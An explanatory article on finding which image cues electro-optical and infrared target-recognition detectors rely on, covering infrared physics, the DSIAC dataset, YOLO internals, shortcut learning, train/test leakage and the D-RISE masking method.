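# Finding out which features an electro-optical or infrared object detector relies on in defence imagery

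## What an electro-optical or infrared detector receives and computes

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Armed forces want such networks to find vehicles, people, ships and aircraft in images from electro-optical (EO) cameras, which work in visible light, and infrared (IR) cameras, which work at longer wavelengths, where much of the signal can be heat. The military calls this kind of software automatic target recognition (ATR). In older ATR software, engineers chose the image properties that counted as evidence, such as the brightness of a small window compared with its surroundings. A neural network learns which properties to use from labelled examples, and nobody can identify them just by looking at the finished network. It may find tanks by the outline of the hull, the heat of the exhaust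 or the track the vehicle is driving on, and each of these cues fails in different circumstances. To find out which cue the network uses, an auditor needs to know what the image contains and what the network does with it.

### Reflected light and emitted heat

A visible-light camera covers wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 micrometres and records sunlight, moonlight or lamplight reflected by the scene. Short-wave infrared, from about 1 to 3 micrometres, is also mostly reflected light, because a surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) radiates most strongly near 9.7 micrometres and gives off almost nothing below 3. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) lists short-wave infrared among the bands where emitted radiation dominates, but that is true only of very hot things such as flames.

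Long-wave infrared (LWIR), about 8 to 14 micrometres, spans that peak, so a long-wave image shows mainly emitted heat. Mid-wave infrared (MWIR), about 3 to 5 micrometres, shows both emitted heat and reflected sunlight. Hot metal is very bright in this band because the peak shifts to shorter wavelengths as temperature rises, reaching about 4.1 micrometres at 700 kelvin. In *Diurnal Variation of Desert Midwave Infrared Images*, Constantikes, Thomas and Claussen report on images of a desert in the south-western United States taken in January 1996. By day, plants reflected enough sunlight to appear warmer than the air. Daytime mid-wave video can also contain shadows, because a surface that reflects the sun goes darker in the shade, although Kwan, Chou and colleagues (2019) state in *Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos* that mid-wave video contains none.

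An infrared camera measures radiation, and FLIR's *IR Imaging Radiometry Handbook* points out that any temperature it reports is an apparent temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give the same reading. A real surface emits only a fraction of the radiation that a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. This fraction, called emissivity, runs from 0 to 1. An opaque surface's reflectivity is one minus its emissivity, so a surface with an emissivity of 0.7 reflects 30 per cent of the radiation that falls on it. These differences can create contrast between objects at the same temperature. For example, if two opaque panels at 300 kelvin face a cold sky at 250 kelvin, and one has an emissivity of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the first appears to be at 296 kelvin and the second at about 288, a difference of about eight kelvin. This calculation uses the law for total radiation,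 which is a simplification because a camera records only one band.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor*, put the two sources of contrast into one expression:

C = a × | (emitted by target − emitted by background) + (reflected by target − reflected by background) |

Here C is the difference in camera counts and a is the camera's gain. The two brackets can have opposite signs and cancel. Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much each cause can contribute between 3.7 and 4.8 micrometres. With equal emissivities, a temperature difference of up to 5 kelvin either way changed the radiation by between −20 and +25 per cent, depending on wavelength. With equal temperatures and different materials (a grey plate against road, a steel plate against sand), the radiation differed by 65 to 900 per cent. Those last figures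 leave out the radiation that a poor emitter reflects from its surroundings, which would narrow the gap in a real scene. Even so, the brightness of a patch in an infrared image may depend as much on the surface's emissivity as on its temperature.

A vehicle's infrared signature, its appearance to a particular infrared sensor, changes with the time of day, the weather and the state of the engine. The US Army's *FM 34-81-1*, a field manual on battlefield weather, describes the usual pattern. Metal warms and cools faster than soil and vegetation, so a parked truck tends to look hot against trees in sunshine and cold against them at night. Wind brings the truck and the trees closer to air temperature, which reduces the contrast between them. Rain and snow also reduce the contrast of a parked vehicle, but have little effect on the heat of a running engine, and a moving vehicle may stand out more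 in the rain than it did before.

If the truck is colder than its background at night and hotter by day, the two must match at some point in between. Thermal crossover is the period when target and background have the same apparent temperature and the contrast between them disappears. It normally happens twice a day, though Zhao and colleagues note that cloud, rain, fog or uneven sunshine can cause it at any hour. According to the Army manual, it lasts a few seconds in bright sunshine and several minutes under cloud. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods on air-based collection platforms* reports that crossover is a smaller problem for a camera on the ground, which often has a dark horizon behind the object, than for a drone looking straight down at warm earth. In *Research on the evolution law of ship targets infrared characteristics*, Yuan, Ren and colleagues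 modelled summer satellite images of ships in a port and found that the mid-wave band was better than the long-wave band outside crossover but worse during it.

When a vehicle's engine is running, thermal crossover is only partial, because the hull fades but the engine deck and exhaust stay bright. A detector that relies on the outline and one that relies on the hot spot could score alike most of the time but very differently during those few minutes.

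### From sensor counts to an 8-bit image

Each pixel of an infrared sensor turns radiation into a whole number, called a count. Many cameras use 14 bits, which allows 16,384 levels. The long-wave camera in *Detecting Small Size and Minimal Thermal Signature Targets in Infrared Imagery*, for example, delivers 14-bit frames of 640 by 512 pixels thirty times a second. Most object detectors expect 8-bit images, which allow 256 levels. Two processing steps come between the camera's counts and the detector's input, and both leave traces in the image.

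Non-uniformity correction comes first. Pixels respond slightly differently to the same radiation, so the camera needs a gain and an offset for each one. It usually gets these by viewing one or two surfaces of even temperature. It then subtracts the offset and divides by the gain, and gives pixels it identifies as faulty the value of a neighbour. The correction is never perfect. Constantikes and colleagues found false variations across the sky in some of their images because the surface used for the correction was itself uneven. Some bad pixels also go undetected, and according to *Filter design for small target detection on infrared imagery using normalized-cross-correlation layer* (2020), these often look very much like real small targets.

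Automatic gain control then squeezes the counts into 256 grey levels, with settings that change from frame to frame. Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi (2023), in *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields*, use the simplest version, a min–max stretch. The lowest count in the frame becomes 0, the highest becomes 255, and everything else falls in proportion:

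grey level = 255 × (count − lowest) / (highest − lowest), rounded

If the coldest pixel in a frame reads 6,000 and the warmest reads 6,510, each grey level covers two counts. With nothing else changed, an exhaust, a glint of sun or one faulty pixel reading 11,100 would raise that to twenty counts per grey level.

| Surface | Sensor count | Grey level, hottest pixel 6,510 | Grey level, hottest pixel 11,100 |
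|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 6,180 | 90 | 9 |
| Wheel | 6,194 | 97 | 10 |
| Hull | 6,200 | 100 | 10 |

The truck's brightness was ten levels above the ground's and is now only one level above it. The wheel and hull have merged, so no later processing can separate them. Cameras that clip the extremes or redistribute the levels by histogram avoid the most severe loss, but they make the relation between heat and brightness more complicated. Poster and colleagues made no correction for outlying values and attribute the uneven brightness of their sample images to the stretch.

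The stretch also discards the absolute level. Grey level 100 can represent different amounts of radiation in different frames, so a network that receives only the 8-bit image can use contrast within the frame but not absolute temperature. If an auditor paints out a hot exhaust before the stretch, the rest of the picture becomes brighter, and any change in the detector's output may come from that brightening. Painting out the exhaust after the stretch avoids this problem because the other pixels stay the same.

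The last steps fit the image to the network's input. Networks designed for colour photographs expect three channels, so Poster and colleagues copy the single infrared channel three times. Many pipelines also shrink the image, which does more harm at long range, where a target covers few pixels.

### The DSIAC images

Much of the open research on military vehicles in infrared uses one collection, the *ATR Algorithm Development Image Database* from the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a US defence information service. The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded it in 2006, and some papers call it SENSIAC. It contains mid-wave infrared and visible video, the true position of each target, weather records, and the calculated temperature difference between target and background. DSIAC marks it as approved for public release but makes the final decision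 on who receives it, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes access as limited to researchers in NATO countries.

Each vehicle drives round a circle 100 metres across, so that the camera records it from every side, at distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500. The mid-wave camera filmed by day and night, the visible camera only by day. Each sequence lasts a minute, or about 1,800 frames, and *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) counts 189 mid-wave and 97 visible sequences. There are ten vehicle targets, but most of the work on explaining detectors concerns eight: a pickup, a sport utility vehicle (SUV), the BTR70 armoured personnel carrier, the BRDM2 scout car, the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle, the T72 tank, the ZSU23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the 2S3 self-propelled howitzer. In *Improving Object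 Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, a study by the Alan Turing Institute and the US Army Research Laboratory, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) left out the other two, the MT-LB carrier and the D20 towed gun, because they always appear together and one often hides the other. They also kept to distances of 1,000 to 2,000 metres, partly to save training time and partly because more distant vehicles have too little detail. They used only the night-time mid-wave frames, which meant they did not have to simulate sunlight in their synthetic images.

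*Detection and Confirmation of Multiple Human Targets Using Pixel-Wise Code Aperture Measurements* (Kwan, Gribben and colleagues, 2020) gives the mid-wave camera's field of view as 3.4 by 2.6 degrees, over 640 by 480 pixels. These figures are enough to calculate how much of the scene one pixel covers. Poster and colleagues measured the average box sizes below.

| Distance | Average target box (pixels) | Width of scene per pixel |
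|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 60.8 × 23.7 | 9 cm |
| 1,500 m | 39.6 × 15.7 | 14 cm |
| 2,000 m | 30.3 × 11.7 | 19 cm |
| 5,000 m | 12.2 × 4.4 | 46 cm |

At 2,000 metres, a wheel one metre across covers about five pixels and an exhaust outlet about one. In the frames that Kwan, Gribben and colleagues used, taken from 500 to 1,500 metres, the average person measured about 19 by 10 pixels. Specialists in "small" infrared targets usually mean even smaller ones, under 9 by 9 pixels by the definition quoted in *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), which have hardly any shape. The vehicles in the 1,000 to 2,000 metre subset still have an outline and a few bright or dark patches inside it. Having so few details limits the number of cues a detector could be using, which helps the auditor, but the cues are so close together that a blurred map of important regions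 may cover several at once.

Gaps in the collection affect any finding from it. The setting is dry scrubland in favourable weather, with nothing blocking the view, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The vehicles are driving in every sequence, so their engines are presumably always warm. A detector trained only on these images has had no examples of a cold, parked T72.

### From image to boxes

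Mital and colleagues used YOLOv8, which belongs to the widely used YOLO ("you only look once") family of detectors. They took a version that its developers had trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and trained it further on the infrared frames. Some of its internal features may therefore come from the everyday photographs. Detectors in this family turn an image into boxes through much the same steps.

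The first part of the network is the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the input values under them and adds the products. The results from each grid form a feature map, an image-like array with high values wherever the pattern in the weights is present. Early maps respond to edges and spots, and later ones to combinations of these. Some layers move the grid two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the map. A map's stride is the distance between its neighbouring values, measured in pixels of the original image. YOLOv8 makes its predictions from maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32.

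Mital and colleagues cropped their frames and halved the resolution, to 128 by 256 pixels. An average vehicle at 2,000 metres then measures about 15 by 6 pixels. On the finest of the three maps, the vehicle is two cells wide and less than one cell high, and on the coarsest it is a fraction of a cell. Safdar and colleagues added an output with a finer grid to their own detector for this reason.

A cell in a late feature map draws on far more of the image than its own patch. Its receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. The width of this field starts at 1 pixel, and each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. Three layers of 3 by 3 weights, the first two with a stride of 2, give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. Real backbones have dozens of layers, and Poster and colleagues list 725 pixels for YOLOv5, an earlier member of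 the family, which is wider than a whole DSIAC frame. Pixels near the centre of the field count for much more than those at the edge, so the effective region is smaller, but the design does not prevent background such as a hillside from affecting the score of a tank.

The neck then merges the coarse and fine maps and passes the result to the detection head. For each cell, the head calculates the position and size of one candidate box and a raw score for each class. A squashing function turns each raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1. For an input of 128 by 256 pixels, the three grids have 512, 128 and 32 cells, so the head produces 672 candidates, nearly all with scores close to zero. Some other designs adjust preset box shapes, called anchors, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify each one separately.

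Several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same vehicle. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats with what is left. The operator sees only the boxes that remain. A small change to the image can give a neighbouring cell's box the highest score, so the screen shows almost the same box even though the original candidate's score may have dropped. Anyone explaining a detection therefore has to choose whether to explain the original candidate's score or the score of whichever box is displayed.

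The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A given error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If the true box is 30 by 12 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is four pixels off both horizontally and vertically, they share 26 × 8 = 208 pixels out of 512, an IoU of 0.41. For an object ten times as large in each dimension, the same error gives an IoU of 0.91.

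Under the standard accuracy score, mAP50, a predicted box is correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object that hasn't already been matched to another box. For each class, the evaluator ranks all the predictions by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP50 is the mean over the classes. Poster and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold because it puts less weight on exact box edges around tiny targets. Scores labelled mAP may not be comparable between papers, since Kwan, Gribben and colleagues use that label for the IoU.

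### In what sense the detector is opaque

Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication in this calculation. But the small version of YOLOv5 has 7,020,913 parameters, by Safdar and colleagues' count, and none of them is labelled "exhaust" or "gun barrel". The weights determine what the detector will do with any image, but a person cannot read them as a description to check against a vehicle.

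People who ask what a detector "relies on" may be asking any of three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

- **Where** in the image are the pixels that affect the score? An attribution map, which gives each region a number for its influence on one output, is an attempt to answer this.
- **What** is the cue in those pixels? It could be heat, an outline, a texture, or simply the size of a bright patch.
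- **Which internal feature** encodes the cue? This means a pattern of activity inside the network, in one unit or in a combination of many.

The location of a feature is easily mistaken for evidence of what the feature is. Mital and colleagues' maps marked a patch towards the rear of the BTR70. In their main text, they attribute the confusion with other vehicles to the hot exhaust there, but in their supplement they describe the same patches as features around the wheel arch. The maps are compatible with both explanations because the exhaust and wheel arch are a few pixels apart. Mital and colleagues say that their maps give only a feature's location, and suggest that studying the network's internals could reveal what the feature is.

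Finding a unit that is active whenever a hot exhaust is in view does not by itself show that the detector relies on the exhaust. The unit encodes that cue, but if the later layers give it almost no weight, the detector would return the same boxes without it.

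## Why accuracy alone does not earn trust

A detector's accuracy is usually measured on test images that the developer kept out of training. The score measures how often the detector is right on images like those, but not which cues it relies on, and other images may lack those cues. The danger is that the detector relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not part of the object, such as the road where the army happened to film it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and a shortcut can reduce errors as well as a gun barrel can. If the test images come from the same filming sessions as the training images, the shortcut works on them too and the score stays high.

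### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of tanks and 1,000 of trucks. The camera crew took 95 per cent of the tank images on one range at dawn, and 95 per cent of the truck images at other places and times. The training images have the same proportions.

Two detectors could both find every vehicle and draw good boxes but choose the class differently. One uses only the background, and labels a vehicle "tank" if the scene is the range at dawn and "truck" otherwise. The other uses the vehicle's outline and gets the class right 90 per cent of the time in any setting.

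| Images | Number | Background detector correct | Outline detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks on the range at dawn | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Trucks on the range at dawn | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Tanks elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Trucks elsewhere | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| **Whole test set** | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| **New terrain, half tanks** | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 1,800 (90%) |

The background detector is the most accurate on the test set, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick it. On new terrain it labels every vehicle a truck, including the tanks. Its mAP50 falls from about 0.90 (95 per cent precision up to 95 per cent recall for both classes) to 0.25 (average precision of zero for tanks and 0.5 for trucks).

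The background detector gets all 100 images of trucks on the range and tanks elsewhere wrong, so an evaluator who scored each combination of class and setting separately would notice the shortcut. But if the crew had filmed every tank on the range at dawn and every truck elsewhere, the test set would contain no such images, and no analysis of the test scores could expose the shortcut.

In infrared, the time of day can be a shortcut even in 8-bit images, because they still show whether a truck is brighter or darker than the trees behind it. If a crew filmed all its parked trucks at night, when they tend to look colder than the trees, a network could learn that trucks are darker than trees.

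### Leakage between video frames

Leakage means that the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test images. Collections of everyday photographs have a little leakage. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports some overlap in all five collections it examined, including a loose match for about 1.4 per cent of the test images in COCO. In video, leakage can affect nearly every test image.

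The vehicles in the DSIAC collection drive round a circle at 10 miles an hour while the camera records 30 frames a second. Between frames, a vehicle moves 15 centimetres, which is less than two pixels at 1,000 metres, and turns by about a sixth of a degree. If a developer puts a random 70 per cent of the frames into training, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. Nearly all the videos also show a single vehicle, so a detector could identify the vehicle from anything that identifies the video, such as the exact direction of the camera, the warmth of the ground that night or an uncorrected faulty pixel.

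Safdar and colleagues trained their detector, YOLOatr, on day and night video of four vehicles at 1,000 to 2,500 metres, then tested it under two protocols. In the "correlated" protocol, the test frames came from the same distances and therefore the same videos, since the collection has only one video for each combination of vehicle, distance and day or night. In the "decorrelated" protocol, the test frames came from the videos at 3,000 metres.

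| Detector | mAP50, same distances | mAP50, 3,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s (the standard model they modified) | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

The paper's text gives 27.1 per cent for the standard model at 3,000 metres, but its table gives 26.3, which matches the reported 11.4-point gain. At that distance, YOLOatr scored 62.2 per cent for the T72 tank and 16.3 per cent for the pickup.

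Safdar and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because the vehicles were smaller and less detailed and the clutter around them was different. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A vehicle at 3,000 metres is only a sixth smaller in the image than one at 2,500, and YOLOatr's training included random resizing by up to 30 per cent, so it had already seen vehicles that small. But the distance and the video changed together, so the results do not show how much of the 99.6 per cent came from leakage. A fairer test would train at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 metres and test on new videos at 2,000, where vehicle sizes would fall within the range seen in training.

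Mital and colleagues say that earlier DSIAC studies sampled training and test frames evenly from the same videos, which can make scores unrealistically high. They instead split the frames by the direction the vehicle was facing, with a gap of 50 degrees between training and test views. At the vehicles' speed, that gap is about ten seconds of driving, enough to remove near-identical frames. But every video shows the vehicle from all sides, so the training and test frames still share the same terrain on the same night. Their best score, 96.1 per cent, is evidence that the detector copes with unfamiliar views of a vehicle, but this split does not test it in unfamiliar places.

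Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured the effect of leakage on visible-light drone video. With a random split, a small YOLOv8 model scored 38.0 per cent on the validation images, which developers use to judge progress, but 29.1 per cent on separate test images. They then grouped the frames by video, merged groups that looked alike, and kept each merged group on one side of the split. The detector performed about the same on the test images, at 29.2 per cent, but its validation score fell to 30.6 per cent, a much closer estimate of that performance.

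Developers of infrared detectors have begun to take similar precautions. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) describes a new split of a thermal drone dataset that leaves fewer similar or consecutive videos in different parts. In *A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark and the MaxSPD-YOLO Detector*, Rizwan, Khan and Kamran (2026) kept a driving dataset's original test set and split the rest into training and validation in blocks of 50 consecutive frames, about 25 seconds of driving. When they compared small versions of the visible images across the splits, the closest matches to the test images showed the same street on a different drive. Keeping whole videos together therefore does not guarantee that the test images show new places. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes road-mapping research in which scores fell significantly when the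 training and test sets came from different locations.

An auditor can check a finished train/test split for leakage by deliberately moving test images into the training set and measuring how much accuracy rises. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that when the training set was clean, accuracy rose by more than 12 per cent at each of the first two steps. When the split already had leakage, adding more never raised the scores by over 5 per cent. A small rise is therefore a warning sign of existing leakage, though these thresholds come from one collection of driving images.

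### The Air Force missile test

A detector can also fail because the conditions of use differ from those in training, even if nobody has shown that it used a shortcut. A frequently cited example is a US Air Force test described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news round-up of 13 December 2021). An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

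He blamed "the wrong training data", and no fuller explanation is public. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered. Defense One does not report whether the sensors were visible, infrared or radar, how many images the test used, or how the Air Force calculated either percentage. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test.

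The 90 per cent figure suggests that confidence scores would not have warned an operator. If the scores were reliable, detections scored at 90 per cent would be correct nine times in ten. But the function that produces the scores only ensures that they fall between 0 and 1. Developers can adjust the scores to match the error rate on images they have, but the adjusted scores may still be badly wrong for images from a new sensor or angle.

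### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous example of a shortcut is probably fiction. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network gets every held-back photograph right, then does no better than chance on new photographs from the Pentagon. The photographer had taken all the original tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

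Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected many versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and could not find a primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and which pictures were sunny. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told the story with the tanks in sunshine and called it a legend. In 2011 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said the difference came from the way the film was developed.

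Two parts of the background have better support. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built an early layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their 1964 paper does not mention a failure, and a related 1962 report describes a filter that removes overall brightness. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank recognition about fifty years earlier and suggesting there that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no record that anyone checked. Branwen thinks that the talk was about Kanal's work and that people later retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding, which is plausible but unproven.

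Branwen recommends using real cases instead. In one, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles. Its accuracy was surprisingly good, and the team discovered the problem only when an attribution map highlighted the bubbles instead of the insects. Radar researchers have likewise found classifiers that recognise targets from the clutter around them. The DSIAC videos carry a similar risk to the insect photographs because each recording session usually shows only one class.

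Branwen also argues that people exaggerate the problem. In a 2011 study he cites, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent on another collection of photographs. This is a large drop, but the classifier was still far from useless. He adds that developers usually train modern networks first on over a million varied images, and that they vary the brightness at random so that the network cannot rely on it. These protections are weaker for military infrared. The DSIAC images come from one site and one mid-wave camera. Safdar and colleagues got slightly better results by training from scratch than by starting with a network trained on everyday photographs. Random brightness changes affect the vehicle and the ground together, so a vehicle that is hotter than the ground in every training image still appears hotter.

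### When testing is enough

Even if accuracy alone does not earn trust, the answer could be better testing rather than explanation. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) defends a version of this view against the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross, which both treat explainability as a factor in responsible use. He argues that soldiers need to know when a system will or won't work, and that they can learn this by training with it, much as a handler learns to work with an animal. A poor explanation could even make a soldier trust a wrong answer. Wood accepts that explanations help the people who design and repair these systems.

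The philosophical form of this position is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises it as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is demonstrably reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Test accuracy is only part of the evidence for reliability, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also lists how far the relevant communities of experts and users endorse the system.

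A detector's reliability is its rate of success under particular conditions. If a fixed camera watches one harbour entrance and the evaluator tests the detector there in every season, a high score is good evidence that it will work there, even if it partly relies on the quay behind the ships. That shortcut will keep working as long as the camera, the quay and the traffic stay the same.

The test also needs enough independent cases. If a detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 trials, that is 1 per cent. DSIAC has 32,400 mid-wave frames of each vehicle, but they come from 18 videos. Counting each video as one trial gives a limit of 15 per cent, whereas treating every frame as independent would give less than 0.01 per cent. Even 15 per cent is optimistic, because all 18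 videos come from the same site.

Broad testing can find serious weaknesses in a detector without explaining any of its detections. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) compared YOLO detectors across several collections of long-wave images. Even the best one missed over 40 per cent of the drones, and did worse with very small drones, cluttered urban backgrounds and thermal crossover. The choice of training data affected the results more than the choice of model.

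Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Eight vehicles, eight viewing angles, five distances, four times of day, four kinds of weather, five terrains and three engine states make 76,800 combinations, even without camouflage or damage. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points to a lack of meaningful criteria for deciding when tests of a learned system have covered enough.

One partial answer comes from software testing, where most failures involve only a few factors at once. An evaluator can therefore aim to cover every pair of values, such as "T72 with a cold engine" or "rain at 2,000 metres". The example above has 575 pairs, and each test case covers 21 of them. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used this approach on handwritten digits to choose test sets that are harder for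 a model. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) sets out a related measure, which counts the combinations that appear in one set of images but not in another. Applied to DSIAC, this measure would show that no vehicle appears with a cold engine, provided that someone had listed engine state as a factor. It cannot reveal a shortcut in something nobody listed, such as bubbles in alcohol.

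Wood concedes that training cannot include every angle, environment and type of weather. He replies that nobody can predict exactly what a human soldier will do on a mission either, and that the important question is whether people can predict how the system will behave in a given situation. But to predict its behaviour in an untested situation, people need some idea of what the detector responds to. If it relies on a hot exhaust, it will probably miss a tank parked overnight. If it relies on the tank's outline, it should find that tank but may miss one half-hidden by bushes. If it relies on the dirt track beside the vehicle, it may miss any tank that leaves the track. Two detectors with the same test score could therefore need different restrictions on their use and different training images to fix their weaknesses.

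Knowing the cue also helps an evaluator with a limited budget decide where to test first, but the evaluator still has to run tests to measure the error rate. A detector may rely on the exhaust in one image and the outline in another, so a cue identified in night-time images may not be the one it uses at noon.

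## Masking parts of the image to find what matters

The most direct way to find out which parts of an image a detector relies on is to cover one part, run the detector again and check whether it still detects the object. By repeating this many times with different parts covered, an auditor can build an attribution map. Masking methods need only the detector's inputs and outputs, so they work even when a supplier doesn't reveal the network's internals. They are slow because each covered image requires a full run of the detector. The results also depend on what the auditor puts in the covered area, and the usual choices come from work on colour photographs and can fail badly in infrared.

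### Random masks: D-RISE

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a five-step method that covers random parts of the image and records how much of the detection is left.

1. Choose the detection to explain, and write it down as a target: a box, a list of class scores with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, and an objectness of 1. Objectness is a score that some detectors give for the presence of any object at all in the box.
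2. Make the masks. Each one starts as a small grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50 per cent chance of being visible. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random position. On a 640 by 480 DSIAC frame, each cell covers 40 by 30 pixels.
3. Multiply the image by each mask and run the detector on the result. Hidden pixels become zero, which is black.
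4. Compare every candidate box that comes back with the target, and keep the highest similarity as the mask's score.
5. Add up all the masks, each multiplied by its score. Regions that were usually visible when the detection survived end up with high totals.

The similarity in step 4 is a product of three numbers:

similarity = IoU of the two boxes × cosine of the two lists of class scores × objectness of the candidate

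The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have no class in common. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a candidate scores well only if it matches in all three respects.

Suppose a detector with two classes, T72 and BMP2, has detected a T72. The image has four regions in a row: the ground behind the tank, its rear half, its front half and the ground ahead. One mask hides the rear half and the ground behind, and the detector returns two candidates. The first has an IoU of 0.50 with the target, class scores of 0.60 for T72 and 0.80 for BMP2, and an objectness of 0.40. Its cosine is 0.60 / √(0.60² + 0.80²) = 0.60, so its similarity is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12. The second has a higher IoU of 0.80, but its class scores of 0.28 and 0.96 give a cosine of only 0.28, and its objectness is 0.30, so its similarity is 0.80 × 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.07. The mask's score is the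 higher of the two, 0.12. The table shows the best candidate under each of four masks.

| Visible regions | IoU | Cosine | Objectness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear, front | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Ground behind, rear | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Front, ground ahead | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Ground behind, ground ahead | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each region's total is the sum of the scores of the masks that left it visible:

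- ground behind: 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49
- rear: 0.78 + 0.48 = 1.26
- front: 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90
- ground ahead: 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13

The rear of the tank has the highest total. The ground behind the tank has nearly four times the total of the ground ahead, but that may only be because it happened to be visible together with the rear. Four masks are too few to tell whether the ground itself matters. Such coincidences mostly cancel out over thousands of masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues generally used 5,000. On an Nvidia V100 processor this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be used for every detection in the image, since only the comparison with the target differs.

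Taking the best match among all the candidates also helps when a mask makes a neighbouring grid cell produce the box that survives non-maximum suppression, because D-RISE compares that box with the target. Petsiuk and colleagues leave out the formula's third factor for detectors that have no objectness score, such as YOLOv8. But the cosine depends only on the proportions between class scores, so scores of 0.80 and 0.08 give the same result as 0.08 and 0.008, and a detection could lose nine-tenths of its confidence without changing the mask's score. Multiplying by the candidate's score for the target class solves this.

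An auditor can also run the same five steps on a vehicle the detector missed, using the true box from the dataset's records and the correct class as the target. The scores will be low, but they may still vary with the masks. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such a case the detector picked up useful evidence but lost it at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression, whereas a map with no clear region suggests that the detector never learned the necessary features. A third possibility for a missed vehicle in infrared imagery is that thermal crossover has removed the evidence from the image.

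When a detector finds an object but gets the class wrong, the auditor can make one map for the wrong class and another for the right one, then subtract one from the other. In one photograph, the difference suggested that the detector had labelled a television as a microwave because of the objects around it. Averaging the maps for many objects of a class can show patterns that a single map would not. The average map for sinks was bright above the box, where the tap usually is, because the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Mital and colleagues similarly averaged maps by the direction the vehicle was facing to study why their detector mistook SUVs for BTR70s.
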